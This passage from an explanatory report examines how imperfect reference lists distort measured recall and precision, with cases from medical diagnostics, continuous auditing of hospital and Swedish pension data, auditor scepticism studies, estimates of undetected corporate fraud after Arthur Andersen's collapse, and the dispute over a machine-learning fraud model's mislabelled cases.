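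A faulty reference can greatly lower the highest score a checker can get. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues (2026) evaluated a test that looks for 16 causes of brain infection in spinal fluid. For most of these, they used an established test as the reference. But when that test's makers validated it for one bacterium, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, it gave four true positives and 12 apparent false positives. If 12 of a reference's 16 positives are false, a perfect new test would detect only four of those supposed infections and score 25%. The researchers therefore used a different reference for that bacterium.

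Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, report that errors in the reference usually make a test look worse than it is. They cite a hypothetical test with a true recall of 98% and an apparent recall of 67.1%. However, precision looks better than it is when few of the flags are genuine. For example, a checker that flagged invoices at random with a true precision of 5% would appear to have a precision of 8.3%, because the reviewer would mistakenly confirm some of its false alarms.

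### When the errors are shared

Suppose the reviewer and the checker both rely on the same outdated price list. The reviewer again wrongly marks the same 38 correct invoices as errors, but this time the checker has flagged all of them too. Everything else stays the same, including the checker's verdicts on the other invoices.

| | True | Apparent, independent errors | Apparent, shared false alarms |
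|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 46% | 89% |
| Precision | 40% | 38% | 74% |

The checker and the reviewer now agree that 74 invoices are wrong, up from about 38. The reviewer still marks 83 invoices and the checker still flags 100, so both apparent scores rise. Three-quarters of the checker's flags look genuine, although most of its flags are false alarms.

A checker's apparent recall can also be too high because it misses the same cases as the reference. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, consider blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid, which gives virtually no false positives but misses about half of patients with the disease. If a new test finds 80 of 100 typhoid patients and its misses are independent of the culture's, it finds 40 of the 50 patients the culture found, so its apparent recall is the correct 80%. If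 the two tests' results in these patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test finds 48 of those 50 and only 32 of the other 50, so its apparent recall is 96%. Depending on how the misses overlap, apparent recall could be anything from 60% to 100% while true recall stays at 80%.

A checker and its reference records can miss the same errors even if neither copies the other, because some errors are harder for everyone to spot. Sherwin considers it reasonable to assume that two tests err independently if, for example, they work by different mechanisms, while Hawkins and colleagues call that assumption "highly questionable" in most cases. Typhoid testing supports the more sceptical view. Blood culture grows living bacteria, whereas a newer type of test detects their DNA. When both start from a blood sample, both can miss a patient whose blood contains few bacteria. Across 16 comparisons with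 blood culture in the review by Storey and colleagues, the DNA tests had a combined recall of 96%, but these comparisons can't show whether that is their real recall or the result of shared misses.

Software that reads dental X-rays has a similar problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a human reading of the same image or unclear. In one study of cadavers, a single digital X-ray showed only 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the dentist and the software both miss it, so the software's miss isn't counted as an error.

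One commercial product had a recall of 92.3% when measured against dentists' readings of the same images, but 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans whose readers did not know the software's results. The two figures come from separate evaluations, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. The scans are imperfect too, although they found 89% of lesions in the cadaver study.

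An evaluator who knows how accurate the reference is can invert the general formula to estimate true recall. In Sherwin's example, correction raises an apparent recall of 76% to 91%. But such corrections usually assume that the checker's errors are independent of the reference's. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method tested performed poorly when the errors were dependent. If the checker and the reference share errors, a correction designed to raise an understated score can further inflate one that is already too high.

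### Re-examining only the disagreements

To find out which was right when a new test and an imperfect reference disagree, many medical researchers have sent only the disagreements to a third test and then recalculated the new test's score. This practice is known as discrepant resolution. The FDA, the US medical regulator, advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which includes an invented example with 220 patients.

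| New test | Older test | Patients | Really have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, so its true recall is 86%. When the older test is the reference, the new test appears to find 40 of 44 patients, or 91%. The researchers then run a perfect third test on the nine patients on whom the two tests disagree, and its results match the new test's in eight cases. They add to the reference the five patients whom only the new test found, and remove the three whom the older test wrongly called positive. The new test now appears to find 45 of 46 patients, or 98%.

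The newer test actually missed seven sick patients, but the older test missed six of them too. Because the two tests agreed on those six, those six never got the third test, and the recalculation counts them as healthy.

Re-examining only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but can't do the reverse, so overall agreement can only rise or stay the same. The FDA notes that even a coin flip used as the third test would raise it. *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) points out that the upward bias remains even when the third test is perfect.

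Some researchers still recheck only the cases where a new test and the reference disagree. Farnsworth and colleagues first found that a new test for brain infections detected 222 of 260 infections identified by the reference methods, or 85.4%. After they investigated only the disagreements, the figure rose to 223 of 234, or 95.3%. Almost all of the increase came from removing 27 supposed infections that the new test had not detected. Many of these may have been false positives by the reference, but in at least five cases a test from the patient's routine care had also been positive. The study reports both figures, so readers can see the effect of the rechecking.

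Hawkins and colleagues show that the score recalculated after resolution is always higher than the original, but that either can be closer to the true score. In the first version of the delivery-note example, re-examining the 397 disagreements would reveal every wrong answer, because no wrong answer matched a wrong entry. In the version with copying, re-examining the 279 disagreements would reveal only 40 wrong answers, and the AI system would seem to have an error rate of 0.4% instead of 1%.

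The two-stage grading of mathematics answers works like discrepant resolution because the judge model reviews only answers that don't match the key. Its review can therefore raise the graded model's score but never lower it. To remove this bias, someone also has to check some of the answers that do match, and a random sample can be enough.

Random faults in a record mostly make a good checker look bad, but they also create disagreements that someone can investigate. When a checker makes the same errors as the record, it can score well despite being bad, and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate because the two agree. A high score against a doubtful record therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as a low one, especially if the checker learned from that record or relies on the same sources.

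## How many errors do continuous auditing systems catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

Researchers can count a checker's misses without relying on an incomplete list of known errors by changing some figures on purpose and counting how many of the changes the checker flags. They know where each of these seeded errors is, so they can calculate recall exactly. But the result holds only for errors like the ones they planted, and the errors that people make or hide in real accounts may be harder to spot. Tests of continuous auditing have used both seeded errors and errors that an organisation had already found and corrected.

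### Predicting a hospital group's daily totals

When a hospital buys supplies, its computers record the order, the delivery and the voucher that authorises payment. In *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014) tested a two-layer continuous auditing system on procurement data from a group of hospitals.

The first layer checks transactions against fixed rules and filters out those that violate one. The second layer predicts daily totals from earlier activity and flags a day as an anomaly if its actual total is too far from the prediction. It makes sense to filter first, because a payment entered with three extra zeros would distort both that day's total and the history used to predict later totals.

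For example, suppose the hospitals usually pay for goods about ten days after they arrive. If goods worth $1 million arrive on 1 March, a model can predict payments of about $1 million around 11 March. This relation is less exact than the billing equation in AT&T's system, because hospitals pay some invoices early and others late. The auditor must therefore decide how large a difference between predicted and actual payments to tolerate. A smaller tolerance catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

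Such a system can detect smaller errors when its predictions are more precise. Suppose the hospitals pay about $1 million a day and the model's predictions are typically off by $400,000. An extra payment of $50,000 would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. The system may detect a huge duplicate payment, but it is unlikely to detect an employee who steals a few thousand dollars at a time.

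### Errors spread over a week

Spreading an error over several days also makes it harder to find. An overpayment of $1.2 million on a single day is three times the usual prediction error, so it stands out. If someone divides the same amount over five working days, each day's total is $240,000 too high, which is well below the usual prediction error.

This is a serious weakness against fraud, because a thief can choose to take the money in instalments. It also matters for honest mistakes. A wrong price in a master price list can add a little to every order for that product, and the extra cost may never be large enough on any one day to trigger an alarm.

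### False alarms in data that nobody had audited

In an experiment where researchers plant errors in the data, a flag on a day without a planted error counts as a false alarm. But if nobody audited the data beforehand, some of those flags may mark errors that were already there. Such flags are useful, but they still count as false alarms because the researchers only know which errors they planted.

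Existing faults can also make the system miss more errors. A model that learns from records with unexplained jumps will treat such jumps as fairly normal and allow larger differences from its predictions, so a planted error has to be bigger to trigger an alarm.

### Correcting errors as the system finds them

A system that runs every day gives people a chance to correct an error before the next day's test. This helps because tomorrow's predictions are based partly on today's figures. If a false delivery of $3 million stays in the records, the model will predict an extra $3 million in payments about ten days later. It may then raise an alarm when those payments don't arrive, or miss a false payment that matches the prediction.

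Only continuous auditing has this advantage of continuous correction, because an auditor who tests a whole year's records at once must use predictions that depend on uncorrected errors.

Correction is easy in an experiment with seeded errors, because the researchers know the original figure and can put it back. A hospital's auditor has to find the right figure in another record, such as a supplier's statement, and that record may also be wrong. An auditor who mistakes a real jump in spending for an error and changes it adds a false figure to the history. Errors that the system misses stay in the data and affect later predictions.

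### A Swedish pension register

Planted errors reveal little about the mistakes that people actually make. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studies real errors in a register kept by SPV, the agency that runs pensions for Swedish government employees. About 250 employers send SPV monthly reports on who works for them. When someone leaves, the employer must report the date and choose one of 20 reasons. Some employers forget, and people can remain in the register as employees for several years after they have left. Employers also sometimes report that someone has left who is still working there.

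The researchers had data on 131,039 people, with more than 130 facts about each, such as salary, type of contract and periods of leave. They needed examples of errors to train a model, so SPV's internal audit expert wrote a formula to find people whose leaving date someone had later added or removed. It found 6,538, about 5% of the total. The researchers used these past corrections as their list of known errors.

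The model was XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees in sequence, each built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The researchers divided the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The model estimates the probability that each person's entry is wrong. The auditor chooses a threshold and investigates every entry whose probability is at or above it.

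| Threshold | Entries flagged | Listed errors found | Apparent false alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17,600 | 4,580 | 13,020 | 26% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 9,260 | 3,330 | 5,930 | 36% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 3,580 | 1,900 | 1,680 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 1,612 | 1,177 | 435 | 73% | 18% |

The precision, recall and counts in the last row come from Svanberg and colleagues. The other counts are approximate because they are based on rounded percentages.

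At a threshold of 0.50, almost three-quarters of the model's flags mark listed errors, but it misses 5,361 of the 6,538 listed errors. At 0.10, it finds 70% of them, but almost three-quarters of its flags look like false alarms. At the lower threshold, the model finds about 3,400 more errors and raises about 12,600 more apparent false alarms, or nearly four for each extra error. It is still much better than chance. Picking 17,600 people at random would find only about 880 of the listed errors, compared with the model's 4,580.

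At the 0.50 threshold, the model finds 18% of the listed errors, with a precision of 73%. The paper at one point misstates this precision as "accurately identifying 73% of errors" when weighing the benefit of the model against the cost of investigation. An agency that relied on that sentence would greatly overestimate how clean its register would be afterwards.

### Errors that nobody had corrected

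Svanberg and colleagues think past corrections probably cover only a fraction of the real errors, because SPV has no practical way to find them all by hand. Some of the 435 apparent false alarms may therefore be undiscovered errors, so the true precision could be well above 73%. The 18% recall applies only to errors that someone had already found.

The gaps in the list also affect what the model learns. In training, an undiscovered error counts as a correct entry, so the model learns to predict which entries are wrong and have been corrected. Suppose SPV and the employers find one error in three, regardless of type. An entry with a 30% chance of being wrong would then have only a 10% chance of being on the list, and a perfectly trained model would give it a score of 0.10. An auditor who read the scores as the probability of an error would underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

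The chance that someone finds an error probably depends on the employer, because it is usually the employer who notices that a departure went unreported. The researchers explained the model's scores using SHAP, which estimates how much each fact about a person raised or lowered the score. Working for one authority lowered the score, which they interpret as a sign that this authority reports reliably, while working for another raised it, which they interpret as a sign of poor data.

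But the list doesn't show whether an authority makes few errors or rarely looks for them. A careless employer that never checks its old reports will have few corrections on record, so the model will learn to treat its reports as reliable. An employer that checks its reports every month may look worse because it finds more of its own mistakes. SPV could settle this by closely examining a few dozen entries from each of the two authorities, including entries the model did not flag.

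The test also treated the register as if all the data had arrived at once, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep working as employers and their habits change. It didn't include continuous correction either, though Svanberg and colleagues expect detection to improve as auditors gradually clean the data.

### More alarms than auditors can investigate

SPV employs about 250 people and has few auditors to check the register. At the lowest threshold in the table, those auditors would have to investigate more than 17,000 entries. Researchers have known since a pilot project at Siemens, the German engineering company, that continuous auditing can produce more alarms than an audit department can handle. Papers from 2006 and 2008 on pilot systems described the problem, and Svanberg and colleagues consider it a main reason few organisations have adopted continuous auditing. They report that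 some auditors go back to sampling or turn the system off.

Continuous auditing systems raise many false alarms because they test every transaction. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of correct transactions produces about two false alarms in a sample of 200, but about 10,000 in a million transactions. The problem gets worse when several rules run together. Svanberg and colleagues imagine a purchasing system that flags payments above $50,000, suppliers less than two years old, contracts without competing bids, and suppliers in tax havens. A legitimate $75,000 purchase from a new technology company would violate the first two rules, while a suspicious $49,999 payment to a 25-month-old supplier would violate neither. If the auditors raise the payment limit to $75,000 to reduce alarms, they can't tell how many will remain until they run the system again.

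The crudest way to reduce the number of alarms is to switch off whole groups of rules, which the researchers behind the early pilots suggested for extreme cases. But nobody then looks for the errors those rules would have caught. Auditors can also investigate a random sample of the alarms, but the sample contains the same proportion of false alarms as the full set, so their time is no better spent.

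### Suspicion scores

Auditors can rank alarms by suspicion score. They decide which warning signs matter, give each a weight and investigate the transactions with the highest totals first. Svanberg and colleagues describe an earlier case study in the internal audit department of a US county, where a system for detecting duplicate payments had flagged 6,980 payments. Only seven were real duplicates. With suspicion scores, the auditors could expect to find four of the seven by investigating about 800 payments, while a random 800 would contain about one.

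This is a large improvement. Precision rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, but auditors would still investigate about 200 payments for every duplicate they found. Three duplicates remained among the roughly 6,000 payments that nobody would check. With only seven real errors, finding one more or one fewer would have changed recall by 14 percentage points.

Suspicion scores also depend on what the auditors already suspect. Auditors might add a rule for entries posted at weekends because they know fraudsters often do this, but a trick that none of them has thought of will get a low score. Wei, Cho and colleagues, in *Outlier Detection in Auditing*, tried to catch such tricks with methods that flag unusual records without a list of warning signs. One method flags transactions with few close neighbours in the data, another flags accounts with extreme balances, and a third flags rare combinations of common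 values. For example, an office may often buy fuel and often pay in cash, but hardly ever pay for fuel in cash.

They tested these methods on an artificial ledger that the accounting firm EY created for teaching. The errors they planted had ordinary values but abnormal relations between those values, so they would have been hard to find with a rule about amounts or dates. The methods performed well on these errors. On a real ledger, an audit team examined the outliers and judged some of them riskier than the team's own suspicion scores had indicated.

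Methods that flag outliers can find errors that the rules miss, but they can also add to the number of alarms. A record may stand out because of a combination of many variables that a person can't easily interpret, and auditors have to examine it to find out whether it is an error or an unusual but genuine transaction.

### Aggregation

Auditors can also test totals rather than single transactions, which gives them fewer figures to examine. Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021) combine the two approaches in *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*. The first layer of their system sorts journal entries into groups, adds them up and sets aside any that don't fit its definitions. The second looks for violations of the company's controls, and the third for statistical departures from the company's usual behaviour. They tested the system on journal entries from a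 construction company and concluded that it made auditing more effective and more efficient.

Adding up figures also makes errors harder to detect. In the hospital example, the daily predictions were typically off by $400,000. If these prediction errors are independent from day to day, they partly cancel out over five days, and the weekly prediction is typically off by about $890,000.

| An overpayment of $1.2 million | Compared with the usual daily prediction error | Compared with the usual weekly prediction error |
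|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 3.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Spread evenly over five days | 0.6 times each day | 1.3 times |

Weekly totals make the spread-out overpayment easier to notice but the one-day overpayment much harder to notice. An auditor could run both tests, but this would raise more false alarms. Neither test would find a small error. Svanberg and colleagues report that tests on highly aggregated data can be as little as 50% accurate.

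### Thresholds

Svanberg and colleagues prefer to have a model estimate the probability of an error and let auditors adjust the threshold until the number of alarms suits them. Auditors can see in advance roughly how many alarms each threshold will produce, and they can start with the most probable errors.

In principle, an entry is worth investigating if the probability of an error multiplied by the value of finding it exceeds the cost of investigating. If an investigation costs $50 and finding an error is worth $500, the threshold should be 0.10. The researchers did not have these figures for SPV, so they could not say which row of the table was best. The calculation also needs accurate probabilities. If only one error in three is on the list, as in the earlier example, an auditor who wants to investigate every entry with at least a 10% chance of error would have to set the threshold at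 about 0.03.

Auditors using rule-based systems can also rank transactions by suspicion score and stop wherever they like, so the paper overstates the difference when it presents thresholds as something those systems can't offer. The trained model does have two advantages: its scores are probabilities, and nobody has to choose the weights by hand. But it needs many past errors. Svanberg and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 and an error rate above 1%, which rules out most work on fraud because known cases are too rare.

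If SPV's auditors have time for only 1,612 investigations, a threshold of 0.50 helps them use that time well, but more than four-fifths of the listed errors fall below it and stay in the register.

### What auditors do with an alarm

An alarm catches an error only if somebody investigates. Auditing standards require professional scepticism, a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the evidence. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, 2020) varied how often an analytical tool's alarms were false. The auditors showed little scepticism towards a warning sign when the false-alarm rate was higher.

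Li's *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* explains why an auditor might hesitate to investigate an alarm. An investigation can delay the report, exceed the budget and annoy the client, and it yields little if the alarm was false. Ignoring alarms from a poor tool can even be sensible, because each one is less likely to be genuine. But the auditor can't tell beforehand which alarms are genuine, so ignoring them also means missing real errors.

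This can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive checker. At the 0.10 threshold, the pension model finds 70% of the listed errors. If auditors grew tired of false alarms and investigated only a random quarter of the flags, they would find about 17.5% of the errors in about 4,400 investigations. Investigating every flag at the 0.50 threshold would find 18% in 1,612 investigations.

Audit firms could try to make auditors more sceptical by rewarding those who investigate. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that consistent rewards increased scepticism significantly, but not when false alarms were more common and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

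Consistent support from a supervisor also seems to help. NC State (2021), Joseph Brazel's university, describes earlier experiments in which he and his colleagues told participants that their supervisor consistently supported scepticism even when it was costly. These participants became more likely to identify and investigate warning signs.

### Tests that auditors inherit

Auditors often use tests that a colleague or a central data team designed. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) studied whether this affects how auditors respond to a warning. They randomly assigned 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, to five groups.

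All the participants examined a fictional company's sales, which had grown in line with its budget and industry. Other measures, such as its number of employees and floor space, had fallen sharply. A company that reports growing sales while shrinking in these ways may have made some of those sales up. Four of the groups saw this information in the same five charts, and the fifth had the data without charts. Everyone also learned that the work was about to go over budget and that a deadline was close.

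One group of auditors read that a colleague had developed the charts. Another group played a limited part in developing them. They wrote down which data they would use and where they would get it, read that they had spent many hours on the work, and made one chart that didn't contain the warning sign. Of the auditors who had taken part, 54% decided that more testing was necessary, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the charts.

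With about 35 auditors in each group, the difference of 28 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 22 points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The researchers also counted how many auditors raised the warning sign with the company's managers or with their own manager, which was 37% in one group and 21% in the other. This smaller difference could more easily be due to chance. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, which publicised the study in September 2025, mixes up the two measures when it reports that 54% both asked for more work and went to their boss or the company's managers.

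Li and colleagues think people feel less responsible for a test they did not help to create. The auditors' confidence in the reliability of the charts did not differ between the groups, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they didn't trust Sam's work. The effect appeared only among auditors with more experience of data visualisations, so it may not disappear as such tools become familiar.

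The researchers also tried a simple remedy, a memo from Sam describing the hours spent choosing, collecting and checking the data. According to NC State, 34% of the auditors who received the memo asked for more testing, compared with 26% of those who inherited the charts without it. The researchers conclude that the memo helps, but with groups of this size, an eight-point difference on this measure alone could easily be due to chance. Even with the memo, about two-thirds of the auditors asked for no further testing, although they could see the warning sign.

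## How many misstatements never enter the list of known ones?

If nobody follows up a warning sign, a fraud may stay hidden for good. It then never reaches the lists of known frauds that researchers use to train and test fraud detectors. In the United States, such lists may contain only about a third of the frauds that companies commit.

### How a fraud gets onto a list

Researchers compile these lists from three main sources. The SEC publishes Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases when it acts against a company, an auditor or an executive over alleged accounting misconduct. Companies publish restatements to correct accounts they have already issued. Shareholders file class action lawsuits claiming that a company misled them, often after its share price has fallen sharply.

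Each source leaves out many frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) says that the SEC can't afford to pursue every case. From 2001 to 2014, enforcement releases averaged 54 a year, compared with 220 class actions. The SEC never issued a release against Enron, whose accounting fraud was one of the most notorious of the century. *Prediction*, a textbook chapter on fraud detection, suggests that this may be because the company went bankrupt soon after the fraud came to light.

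The lists also contain cases that may not be fraud. A restatement can correct an honest mistake, and companies usually settle class actions before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive investors. Dyck and colleagues exclude restatements that only correct clerical errors, as well as lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, but they still call the remaining cases "alleged" fraud.

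A company gets onto a list only if it commits a fraud and somebody detects it:

share of companies listed = share committing fraud × share of frauds detected

The list of known misstatements can't show by itself how many companies commit fraud. If 3% of companies are on the list, perhaps 3% commit fraud and all of them get caught, or perhaps 30% do and one in ten gets caught.

Some frauds are missing from the list only because detection takes time. *Prediction* considers a hypothetical detector trained in September 2002. Of the frauds that the SEC eventually listed, 51% of those affecting the 1997 accounts and 90% of those affecting the 2000 accounts were still unlisted on that date. The training data would therefore have labelled most of these companies as honest.

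### What Arthur Andersen's collapse exposed

Dyck and colleagues estimated how many frauds go undetected by studying companies that suddenly came under much closer examination. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, audited Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists were looking for similar frauds, as were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

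Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Type of case | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
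| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Frauds exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

These ratios estimate the share of frauds detected in normal times if Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Under these assumptions, 14.4% of the other companies also had something to restate, but only 4.9%, about a third as many, did so.

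The first two rows are the most useful because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to discover price fixing, which has also led to class actions. Dyck and colleagues combine the first two rows to estimate that 33% of frauds are detected in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

They then apply this figure to the class actions. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing by 0.33 gives their main estimate, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This combines the rate for class actions with a detection share from two other types of case. With the class actions' own ratio of 0.47, the estimate would be 7%. The same method suggests that 41% of companies misreport their accounts in ways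 that go beyond clerical errors, but many of those misstatements may be minor.

### Is a third too high or too low?

Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of hidden fraud as a lower bound. The new auditors probably missed some frauds, especially because about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds, the detection share in normal times would be about 27% instead of 33%. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more alert at other companies, which raised the number of frauds exposed in the comparison group. The share detected before the scandal was therefore probably even lower.

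If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, however, the ratio would understate the share of frauds detected in normal times. For example, if they committed fraud one and a half times as often, a ratio of 0.33 would mean that half of all frauds are detected in normal times.

Dyck and colleagues found little sign of such a difference. For 1998 to 2000, 16.4% of Andersen's clients and 13.7% of other companies later restated their accounts, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Enforcement releases and class actions were slightly rarer among Andersen's clients. But these figures count only detected cases. If Andersen's auditors were easier to deceive, its clients could have committed more fraud while getting caught equally often.

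Two other tests are more informative. The first uses scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's published accounts, whether or not anyone has caught that company. Andersen's clients did no worse on these scores. For the second, Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded. If Andersen's former clients were more dishonest, they should still have had more cases. The ratio was 0.98 for enforcement releases and 1.12 for restatements. It was 0.63 for class actions, but this doesn't differ reliably from 1 because there were so few cases.

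The results for restatements also hardly change when the researchers leave out any one industry or region. The results for frauds exposed by auditors are less stable because they depend on seven cases among Andersen's former clients. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises the ratio from 0.29 to 0.59.

A harder problem is that the new auditors may have been stricter as well as more thorough. An auditor who fears collapsing as Andersen did may demand a restatement over a borderline judgement that most auditors would accept. Those extra restatements would make the detection rate at other companies look lower than it was. A third is a reasonable central estimate of that rate, but it is a firm upper limit only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies and their new auditors applied the usual standards.

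### A dispute over 17 cases

When lists are this incomplete and frauds this rare, a few labels can determine which detector looks best. In 2020, Bao, Ke and colleagues published a model that predicts accounting fraud from 28 figures in a company's annual accounts. It combines many decision trees and discards most of the honest-looking companies during training, so that the few frauds carry more weight. They took their known frauds from SEC enforcement releases issued through 2018.

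The main test covered 2003 to 2008. For each year, the researchers trained the model on data ending two years earlier and looked at the 1% of companies with the highest predicted risk, or about 60. They compared the model with an older one that applied logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, to 14 financial ratios.

*Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*, a 2020 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the researchers, explains their two performance measures. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen listed fraud above a randomly chosen unlisted company, so guessing scores 0.5. NDCG@k runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model places listed frauds in its top 1%. The researchers considered NDCG@k more useful to regulators, who can investigate only a few companies. The new model scored 0.725 on AUC and 0.049 on NDCG@k, compared with 0.672 and 0.028 for the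 older model.

Many frauds last for several years. If a model learns that a company's 2001 accounts were fraudulent, it may flag the 2003 accounts because they resemble the company's earlier ones, without having learned anything about fraud in general. The paper said that the researchers addressed this by relabelling the earlier years of such frauds as honest in the training data.

Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that the program did not always match a fraud in the training years to the same fraud in the test years. It matched them by case number, but 17 of the 413 cases had two different numbers. For example, the SEC's case against the car parts maker Delphi covered 2000 to 2004, but because of a gap in Delphi's data, the earlier years had one number and the later years another. The program treated them as separate frauds, so the model trained on Delphi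 as a known fraud and then got credit for finding it. An analyst at the time could not have used that label, because the SEC didn't issue its release until 2006.

Ten of the new model's 16 correct flags came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original case numbers, the model found 9 frauds and its precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the older model's 2.6%.

In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied that their conclusions still held. According to Walker (2021), in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, they said that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the labels, and that the model found 10 frauds when they did this. They also pointed to other test periods and argued that a case number alone could be a poor guide, because a fraud may become public before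 the SEC issues its release.

That last argument has some merit, since investors often learn of a fraud years before the SEC acts. But it doesn't justify the relabelling, because a missing figure in a company's data isn't evidence that its fraud had come to light. Walker also objected that the paper had named 2003 to 2008 as its main test period and that the researchers had still not explained why they changed the numbers.

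In 2022 the researchers published an erratum saying that they had meant to relabel every such fraud, but that an error in their program had left out about 10% of them and inflated the results. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) gives the corrected figures for 2003 to 2008.

| | New model, original | Older model, original | New model, corrected | Older model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
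| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.723 | 0.671 |
| NDCG@k | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Listed frauds in top 1% | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

The new model kept its advantage on AUC but lost it on NDCG@k. It can find two more frauds and still score lower on NDCG@k, which gives more credit for frauds ranked near the very top. The erratum put more emphasis on 2003 to 2005, when the new model still led on both measures, and described that period as the cleanest test.

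Walker replied in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* (2022) that the program had worked correctly, that the fault was in the data, and that the erratum misdescribed which test period the researchers had originally preferred. He asked the *Journal of Accounting Research* to investigate possible misconduct. The journal closed the case in June 2023 after its reviewers concluded that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, complains in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (2023) that the *Journal of Accounting Research* never examined how the error arose. Gow doubts that the double numbering was accidental, but argues that the paper should be retracted and republished whatever the cause, because its main result had changed.

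The two sides still disagree about the corrected count. Gow reports that Walker's 2022 answer puts the new model's total at 8 frauds, the same as the older model's, instead of 10. Either way, the numbers are too small to show which model better identifies the riskiest companies. The correct procedure is also odd because it deliberately labels known frauds as honest. Bao and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that this might add errors to the training data. *Prediction* avoids some of the difficulty by using the date of each release, so a company counts as a fraud in training only if the SEC had already said it was one.

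### Treating unlisted companies as unknown

Even with correct dates, a standard detector treats every unlisted company as honest, whereas positive-unlabelled learning treats it as unknown. The usual version trains an ordinary model to predict which companies are on the list, then estimates the probability of fraud by dividing each predicted probability by the share of frauds that get listed.

Suppose 100 companies have very similar accounts, and 12 of them are on the list. If a third of frauds get listed, about 36 of the 100 companies committed fraud. That means about 24 of the 88 unlisted companies, or 27%, committed fraud. The developer can then train a second model in which each of the 88 counts as 27% of a fraud and 73% of an honest company.

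The difficult step is estimating what share of frauds get listed. A common method sets aside some listed frauds, applies the first model to them and averages its predictions. This works if the accounts of fraudulent and honest companies look completely different, because every fraud then has the same predicted chance of being listed. In the example, the accounts look alike, so the average would be 12% instead of 33%, and dividing by it would imply that all 100 companies had committed fraud. An estimate from outside the list, such as the one from Andersen's collapse, avoids this mistake.

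Other versions correct the penalties used to train the detector. Training should penalize the detector for flagging an honest company, but nobody knows which unlisted companies are honest. The program can instead add up the penalties for flagging all companies, honest or not, and subtract the part due to frauds, which it estimates from the listed ones. This method requires knowing what share of all companies commit fraud, and the listed frauds must resemble the unlisted ones.

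Dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change the order of the companies. A regulator with time for 60 investigations would still choose the same 60 companies. The correction gives more realistic probabilities, which matters if the regulator wants to know how much fraud there is or whether a 61st investigation would be worthwhile.

Nor does the correction help if some frauds are more likely to be detected than others, as in these invented figures:

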